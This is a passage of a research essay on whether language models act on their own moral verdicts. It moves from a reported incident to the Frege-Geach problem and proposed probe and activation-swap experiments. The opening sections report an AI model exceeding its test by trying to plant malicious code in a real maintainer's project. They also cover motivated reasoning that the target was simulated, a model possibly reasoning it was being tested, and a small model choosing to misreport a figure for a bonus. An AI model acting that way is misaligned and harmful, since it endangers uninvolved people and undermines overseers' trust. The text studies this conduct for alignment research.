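In July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went far outside its task during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person who had no connection to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's own account (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

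*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the institute's analysis of the episode, published that October. The researchers replayed the episode in a simulation cut off from the internet. Models on long tasks work from a summary of what they have done so far, and the researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real outsider. They then either let the model continue from each version or asked it about the attack.

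After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. After all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but it reasoned more often that it might be in a test of its alignment, so its restraint is hard to interpret.

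The models' written reasoning contained bad arguments. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project included a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers keep such files too. All the arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found clearly invalid supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. It resembles the false arguments that Lu, Song and Wang produced by steering, although nobody was steering Mythos 5. The institute's evidence comes from what the models wrote, so the resemblance is only in behaviour.

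"This would harm a real person" is also a belief about harm, not yet a moral judgement. Externalists and internalists can agree that such a belief moves someone only if they also care about people. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, came closer to the moral question by asking small open models which option was right, and separately making them choose. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. A bonus for getting the average below 30 minutes pays for three jobs, including Dana's. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. But when told "You are Dana" and asked for only the letter of an option, it chose to report 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

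Across 126 scenarios, the model mostly chose the option it had judged wrong in 19%. This is not a general rate of misconduct, since Reblitz-Richardson selected scenarios in which the model was at least sometimes tempted. The model also reasoned before judging but not before acting, which could produce a gap without any temptation. To allow for this, each scenario had a twin without the incentive. With p for the average probability of the wrong option, the part of the gap due to the incentive is

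(p acting − p judging) − (p acting − p judging, in the twin) = (0.44 − 0.26) − (0.28 − 0.16) = 0.06

or 0.054 before rounding, with an interval of 0.021 to 0.086. On a cruder measure that counts only the majority choice, the interval reached zero.

Across all 586 scenarios, the effect was 0.018 for OLMo-3 and 0.028 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For Tulu 3, which another developer tuned from the same base model as Meta's, it was 0.001, indistinguishable from zero. Post-training therefore determines whether a model of this kind acts on its verdicts under pressure. These effects are small compared with the institute's results, which is consistent with the survey: *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap widens sharply once models work as autonomous agents.

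### Weakness of will, two contexts or no motivation

Ben is weak-willed if he repeats the gossip while thinking that he shouldn't. If he condemns gossip when asked about it at lunch, that doesn't show he was thinking it was wrong when he gossiped that morning. Both sets of experiments likewise obtain the model's verdict in a separate run, and the model may never compute it while acting. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs in the institute's replay contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people.

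That suggests a gap between contexts, at least for many of the runs. Reblitz-Richardson also found that reasoning about the stakes before acting moved both affected models back towards their own verdicts, which also suggests such a gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the training details needed to confirm it.

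A probe could be a better test than a separate question. Suppose a researcher has a direction for "wrong" that survives rewording and transfers to new cases, and reads it while the model enters Dana's false figure. If the reading is low, the model isn't making the judgement at that moment, so the result doesn't count against internalism. If the reading is high, she can raise it further and see whether the false entries become less common. A drop would look like weakness of will, in which the model had a real motive to do the right thing but the bonus outweighed it. No change would be evidence against internalism about this model. She should use scenarios where the model sometimes does the right thing, because if it misbehaved every time, she couldn't tell a weak motive from none.

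The nearest existing evidence concerns refusals, and it is unfriendly to internalism in one model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the direction for refusing a request with the direction for judging something wrong, at the last token before the reply. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, well below the 0.41 that unrelated directions can reach in so narrow a part of the activation space. When moral information from one request replaced that in a matched request, OLMo-3's verdicts responded to a broad range of it. Its refusals responded to little beyond harm. Verdicts and refusals may therefore agree in OLMo-3 because harm influences both:

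- the internalist's picture: harm → verdict → refusal
- the common-cause picture: harm → verdict, and separately harm → refusal

In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals drew on a wider range of moral information, so the common-cause explanation may not hold for every model. Refusal is also only one kind of conduct, and a verdict might affect the model's advice or its choices as an agent without affecting refusals.

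Instructions did change conduct in several of these experiments. Sixteen indications that a real person was at risk did not change Mythos 5's attack rate, but one section telling it not to attack nearly ended the attacks. Reblitz-Richardson also wrote scenarios in which obeying a written rule would harm an absent third party, and reasoning first still moved OLMo-3 towards the rule. A model like this might have belief-like verdicts and a separate, trained disposition to comply, which is roughly how an externalist would describe it.

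*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared ten models with 47 people and found that, in both groups, the values they endorsed only weakly matched the values their choices expressed. This gap alone therefore doesn't show that models differ from people. Internalists about human moral judgement have always had to allow for such a gap, so they claim only that a judgement brings some motivation.

They can also defend their claim if a model turns out to have no motivation at all, because the claim covers only sincere judgements. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén cite R. M. Hare's observation that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas", to report what others think. A model that writes "That is wrong" without being motivated by it might be doing the same. This is quite plausible for a base model, whose training rewards it for predicting other people's verdicts. But if lack of motivation is the only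 sign of insincerity, no experiment could ever count against internalism. A researcher would have to decide beforehand what makes a verdict the model's own, for example that the model gives it when the question is reworded, keeps to it when a user pushes back and relies on it when advising someone else. If a verdict met that standard and still didn't motivate the model, an expressivist would have to deny that the model had made a moral judgement, while a realist could say that it had made one without being motivated by it.

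## Moral words under negation, in conditionals and in reported speech

Even a model that sincerely condemns lying will often write about lying being wrong without condemning anything, as in "If lying is wrong, I owe Ben an apology", "Is lying wrong?" or "Ann thinks lying is wrong". Philosophers call such uses embedded, because the moral sentence usually sits inside a longer one that doesn't assert it. Embedded uses have troubled expressivists for over sixty years, since a speaker who isn't condemning anything has no obvious attitude to express. Unlike plain assertions, these uses would also let a researcher separate what a moral state represents from whether the model accepts it.

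### Geach and the little brother

Geach set out the problem with a short argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The argument is valid, but only if "lying is wrong" means the same in both premises. Otherwise it fails in the same way as this argument, where "bank" changes meaning: "Ana is at the bank, asking for a loan. If Ana is at the bank, her feet are wet. So her feet are wet."

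Someone who asserts the first premise condemns lying, but someone who asserts the conditional condemns nothing and may even think that lying is fine. If "lying is wrong" gets its meaning from being used to condemn, it seems to mean something else after "if", and the argument no longer works. This is the Frege-Geach problem. According to Woods, in *The Frege-Geach Problem*, it arises for any view that explains a sentence's content by its force, which is roughly what a speaker does in uttering it. Realists avoid the problem because, on their view, "wrong" stands for the same property in both premises.

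Since R. M. Hare, expressivists have replied that a word can keep its meaning in sentences that do different jobs. Schroeder (2008), in *How expressivists can and should solve their problem with negation*, points out that "Grass is green" and "Grass is not green" are true in different conditions, yet nobody concludes that "green" has changed its meaning. Expressivists therefore need rules that derive the attitude a longer sentence expresses from the attitudes that simple sentences express. The rules must also explain why valid arguments are valid.

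Blackburn proposed in 1984 that a conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. On this account, the second premise expresses approval of letting disapproval of lying lead to disapproval of getting one's brother to lie. A person who accepts both premises but doesn't mind getting a brother to lie has attitudes that clash. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* sets out the main objection, that clashing attitudes are a fault in the person, not a contradiction in what the person says. If clashing attitudes were enough to make a statement contradictory, a case of Moore's paradox such as "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is" would be a contradiction.

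A minimal notion of truth doesn't obviously solve the problem either. Dreier imagined people who say "Hiyo, Bob!" to get Bob's attention and later start saying "Bob is hiyo" for the same purpose. The new sentence fits grammatically after "if", and everyone knows the rules for reasoning with "if". But it is hard to say what "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about" means.

### Where to put "not"

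Conditionals are complicated, so Schroeder thinks expressivists should first explain why "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" are inconsistent. Nicholas Unwin showed that even this is hard. "Fred thinks that lying is wrong" has three places for a "not", and "Fred disapproves of lying" has only two:

| What Fred thinks | In terms of disapproval | Schroeder's solution |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks that lying is wrong | He disapproves of lying | He is for blaming people for lying |
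| He does not think that lying is wrong | He does not disapprove of lying | He is not for blaming people for lying |
| He thinks that not lying is wrong | He disapproves of not lying | He is for blaming people for not lying |
| He thinks that lying is not wrong | ? | He is for not blaming people for lying |

If Fred has never considered whether lying is wrong, he doesn't think that it is wrong. If he has considered it and decided that lying is permissible, he thinks that it is not wrong. He doesn't disapprove of lying in either case, so the presence or absence of disapproval can't distinguish the two.

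"Lying is not wrong" can't be explained as disapproval of something else. Suppose it expressed disapproval of x. To contradict "Lying is wrong" in the way that inconsistent beliefs contradict each other, x would have to be incompatible with lying. By the same reasoning, "Not lying is not wrong" would express disapproval of some y that is incompatible with not lying. Then nobody could do both x and y, because x excludes lying and y requires it, so the two sentences would contradict each other. But anyone who thinks lying is optional can consistently accept both.

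Most expressivists fill the gap with a new attitude, tolerance. Schroeder objects that this leaves the inconsistency unexplained. Someone who believes both that grass is green and that it is not green is inconsistent because belief is a single attitude and the two things believed can't both be true. Disapproval and tolerance are different attitudes towards the same act, and nobody has explained why a person can't consistently have both. "Lying is wrong and stealing is wrong" would also need a new attitude, and its negation would need yet another.

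Gibbard treats the content of "Lying is not wrong" as all the world-plan pairs that "Lying is wrong" excludes. Schroeder replies that this describes the attitude expressivists need without showing that it exists. In Gibbard's 2003 version, a complete plan also never leaves the planner indifferent between options, so thinking that lying is not wrong is the same as thinking that not lying is wrong. Dreier fixed this by allowing indifference, but that still didn't explain why thinking that lying is wrong is inconsistent with thinking that it is not wrong.

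Schroeder's own solution is to add structure. In the last column of the table, Fred always has the same attitude, being for something, and blaming and not blaming are inconsistent in the ordinary way. A serious drawback is that, to handle sentences that mix moral and factual parts, Schroeder has to treat ordinary belief as being for something too, roughly for proceeding as if the thing believed is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this ironic, since the tradition began by separating moral language from descriptive language. Schroeder himself doubts that the approach will extend to tense and words like "might".

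Incurvati and Schlöder instead take the clash between assent and dissent as basic and use it to explain "not" in sentences on any subject. They argue that this is no less explanatory than starting from a single attitude. It also seems to require far fewer assumptions than positing a new clash for every kind of sentence.

Chrisman thinks inferentialists don't face the problem. Someone who asserts Geach's conditional undertakes to reason in a certain way, so that anyone who also accepts that lying is wrong is entitled to the conclusion. "If" works the same way in sentences about the weather. Blackburn later said similarly that a speaker who asserts "either this or that" is "tied to a tree" and must take one branch if the other breaks. The difference, for Chrisman, is that Blackburn's commitment is a state of mind, which expressivists then have to describe, while an inferentialist's is a public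 standing. An inferentialist can also explain what is wrong with "hiyo", since nothing counts as a reason for saying that Bob is hiyo and nothing follows from it.

This works well for arguments people have aloud. But someone can also work through Geach's argument silently, and must then be in some state that connects the first premise to the conditional. A researcher could look for that state in a language model.

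### Testing a direction on embedded sentences

Lying is a bad test example, because a model that already treats getting a child to lie as wrong will accept the conclusion without the premises. Geach's argument is also in the textbooks, so a model may recall it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on Moore's paradox in *Assertion and Belief*. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in over 89% of their written reasoning, so they may have been recalling philosophy rather than working out an answer. An argument about sailors whistling and humming on deck would be a safer test.

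The researcher first uses plain assertions to find a candidate direction for wrongness, which is the difference in mean activations between sentences like "Whistling is wrong" and sentences like "Whistling is common". She then looks for an endorsement direction, using only factual sentences, by contrasting clauses that are asserted with clauses that are merely supposed, denied or reported. She reads both directions at the end of each sentence because most current models process text from left to right, so in "Whistling is wrong, or so Ann thinks" the activation at "wrong" is the same as in the plain assertion.

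She might find two separate states, one for content and one for endorsement, or only a single state that rises when the text endorses the claim that whistling is wrong. These invented readings illustrate both outcomes:

| Sentence | Two states: content | Two states: endorsement | Single state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistling is wrong. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Whistling is not wrong. | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
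| If whistling is wrong, the captain will say so. | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Is whistling wrong? | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ann thinks whistling is wrong. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Whistling is common. | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The endorsement column shows whether the text presents the clause about whistling, with any "not" removed, as true. The reading is slightly raised when the text reports Ann's opinion, which could be sensible, since her opinion is some evidence for the clause.

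The content column proves little by itself. A detector for the word "wrong" would produce the same readings, and Liga and colleagues found sparse-autoencoder features that mostly detect "morally". The researcher should therefore reword the sentences and then swap readings between them. If h is the activation in one sentence, g the activation at the matching place in another, and u the unit vector for a direction, then

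h′ = h + ((g − h)·u)u

gives h the other sentence's position along u and leaves everything else alone. The model reads a first premise, followed by "If whistling is wrong, humming is wrong", and the researcher asks what follows about humming:

| First premise | Swap | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Whistling is wrong. | Put its content reading into the "if" clause | Humming is wrong, as before |
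| Whistling is wrong. | Put the content reading of "Whistling is common" into the "if" clause | Nothing about humming |
| Ann thinks whistling is wrong. | Give the report the endorsement reading of a plain assertion | Humming is wrong |
| Whistling is wrong. | Give it the endorsement reading of the report | Nothing about humming |

The swap in the top row tests Geach's point. If the clause has the same content in both premises, exchanging the readings should make no difference. But that would also happen if the model never used the direction, so the result supports Geach's point only if the swap with "Whistling is common" breaks the argument.

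Negation can also be used to test whether a model represents moral claims only on a scale from disapproval to approval. "Whistling is not wrong" and "Nobody has decided whether whistling is wrong" would both fall near the middle of that scale, so a model that draws different conclusions from them must be using something besides the scale.

### What the outcomes would mean for the theories

Two states would count against a simple view like Ayer's, given the bridge assumption that a competent model's states work like those of human speakers. One would represent what "wrong" contributes to a sentence, and it would be active even when nobody disapproves of anything.

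Current versions of all three theories could accept the same result. A realist would say that the content state represents an act as having a property and that the endorsement state turns this into a belief. Gibbard could identify the content with a set of world-plan pairs and endorsement with ruling out the rest. For "whistling is wrong", Schroeder could identify the content with blaming people for whistling and endorsement with being for blaming them. An inferentialist would expect one state that links the sentence to its reasons and consequences, and another that marks when a speaker has taken on the commitment. The result can't show which theory is right, because expressivists designed their replies to Geach to provide contents that stay the same when the attitude is missing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realist could use Gibbard's pairs to represent beliefs about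 moral properties.

A single state that rises only with endorsement would be a problem for all three, since each needs something common to the plain premise and the conditional. Geach's objection would also apply to the model, so the finding would support Ayer less than it seems to. If disapproval is all that "wrong" contributes, and it is missing from the conditional, the model has nothing to connect the conditional with the first premise. If the model then failed to draw the conclusion, it wouldn't be competent with "wrong" and would be poor evidence about competent speakers. If it drew the right conclusions anyway, it must represent the shared content somewhere, and the researcher most likely missed it.

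The endorsement direction could better distinguish between the theories. Realists would expect the same direction to work for "Whistling is wrong" and "Whistling is common", and so would Schroeder, whose theory has only one basic attitude. An expressivist who relies on tolerance would expect "Whistling is not wrong" to involve a different attitude from "Whistling is wrong". Horgan and Timmons, who accept a new kind of attitude for every logical form, would expect many more attitudes. Lu, Song and Wang's axis seems to track acceptance of both moral and factual claims. This fits a single attitude better, but they didn't test the axis on embedded sentences.

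### The nearest evidence

No published experiment appears to have run this test on moral sentences. The closest study of moral verdicts under negation measured only the models' answers. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal such as "He should rob the store", said of a man who can't afford surgery for his daughter. They asked separately about "He should not rob the store". A model that always reaches a definite verdict should agree with exactly one of the two, so its two rates of agreement should add up to 1. The four small open models had rates of 0.24 for "should" and 0.23 for "should not", so they rejected most proposals however they were phrased. The rates were 0.25 and 0.66 for the American commercial models, and 0.37 and 0.79 for the Chinese ones.

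The paper's headline figure shows a larger change. It counts rejecting "should not" as endorsing the act, so the small models appear to endorse 24% of the acts when the prompt says "should" and 77% when it says "should not". People who read a sample of the responses found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements by this method were not endorsements. They estimated that actual support, averaged over all the models, was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". This suggests a much smaller effect, though the average may hide opposite shifts in different models.

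The audit also tests a different negation from the one that troubles expressivists. A person who thinks the robbery is optional can reject both "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". The first roughly means that not robbing is wrong and the second that robbing is wrong, so neither denies that anything is wrong. Elkins and Chun acknowledge that both proposals can be false, and note that only one of 198 responses described an act as permissible but not required. Their results show that some models give unstable advice, but can't show what happens to a moral state when a moral claim is negated.

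In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on factual statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes labelled nearly all the true negated statements false and the false ones true, as if the "not" weren't there. By the middle layers, they worked on both affirmative and negated statements. A researcher who tested a moral direction at only one layer could therefore get either outcome for the negated row of the whistling table, depending on the layer. The model may matter too, since *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the model than on the type of probe.

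The nearest evidence on reported judgements comes from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had four models judge original and altered versions of 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same post would. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3%. Some of that may come from the instructions rather than the story, because the retold versions dropped the forum's jargon and had their own prompts. Changing the instructions affected verdicts more than any other change in the study.

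Some of the alterations added an embedded judgement. Adding "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" made the models more likely to blame the narrator. This resembles "Ann thinks whistling is wrong", but changing the verdict isn't a mistake here, since other people's opinions are evidence. Having the narrator add "I don't think I did anything wrong here" often increased the blame too. The models may have treated this as a sign of defensiveness, as a person might, or the word "wrong" may have increased the blame despite the "don't". Distinguishing these explanations would require reading the models' internal states, which the study didn't do.

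Models sometimes respond to moral words regardless of who is using them. In *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), many models labelled passages as moralising because they contained words such as "duty" or "wrong", even where the words were descriptive or inside a quotation. Zheng and colleagues, who used non-moral sentences, found more sensitivity to whether a speaker asserts something. Models that reasoned before answering accepted "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" 53 percentage points more often when a pupil was reading the first part from a worksheet. The same change of setting raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence by only 6 points. These results concern whether a speaker makes sense, so they don't show whether the models use a separate endorsement state.

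Liga and colleagues come closer to the mechanism by showing that the attention heads behind their models' moral verdicts also matter when the prompt contains a plain question or no request for a verdict. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing ten such heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. This suggests that the same heads evaluate an act whether or not the prompt includes a request for a verdict. But the prompts describe acts and leave the verdict to the model, and none of those reported contains a verdict that someone denies, supposes or attributes to another person.

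Reblitz-Richardson's dilemma probes test whether a model builds a complex moral state from simpler ones, as any theory with fixed word meanings would lead one to expect. Reblitz-Richardson used 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each pair of moral foundations. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. A probe for each pair learned to tell the dilemmas from neutral sentences. The paper then measured how much of the probe's direction lay in the plane of the two foundations' own directions:

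S = (length of the part in the plane)²

where the whole direction has length 1. In OLMo-2 1B, the average was 0.118, against 0.044 for planes of two foundations that weren't in the dilemma. These figures use the best layer for each pair, and averaging over all layers gives 0.091 and 0.039. The difference is real, but a score of 0.118 still puts a dilemma's direction about 70 degrees from the plane of its own foundations, compared with 78 degrees for the wrong ones.

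About 88% of each direction is therefore something else. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that this remainder represents the conflict itself, but notes that the dilemmas are small stories while the foundation sentences are plain statements, so it may largely reflect style. A dilemma also combines two moral concerns without an "if" or a "not" to change what the speaker is committed to. The experiment didn't alter any activations, so it can't show that the model uses the parts to reach a conclusion.

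*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) has the design most like the swap test. Schouten and colleagues gave Llama-2 and OLMo models pairs of statements about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water" and "The children are wet", each followed by a word marking it as correct or incorrect. They found a truth direction, moved the premise's activation along it, and checked whether the conclusion's activation moved along it too. The results suggest that it did, so the models seem to use this direction for part of the inference. The probes also reacted to premises unrelated to the conclusion, which a moral version would have to control for. The experiment changed how far the model accepted a premise, which corresponds to the endorsement swaps in the whistling test. Nobody seems to have tried the content swap, which would show whether "wrong"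 has the same meaning for a model when it follows "if".
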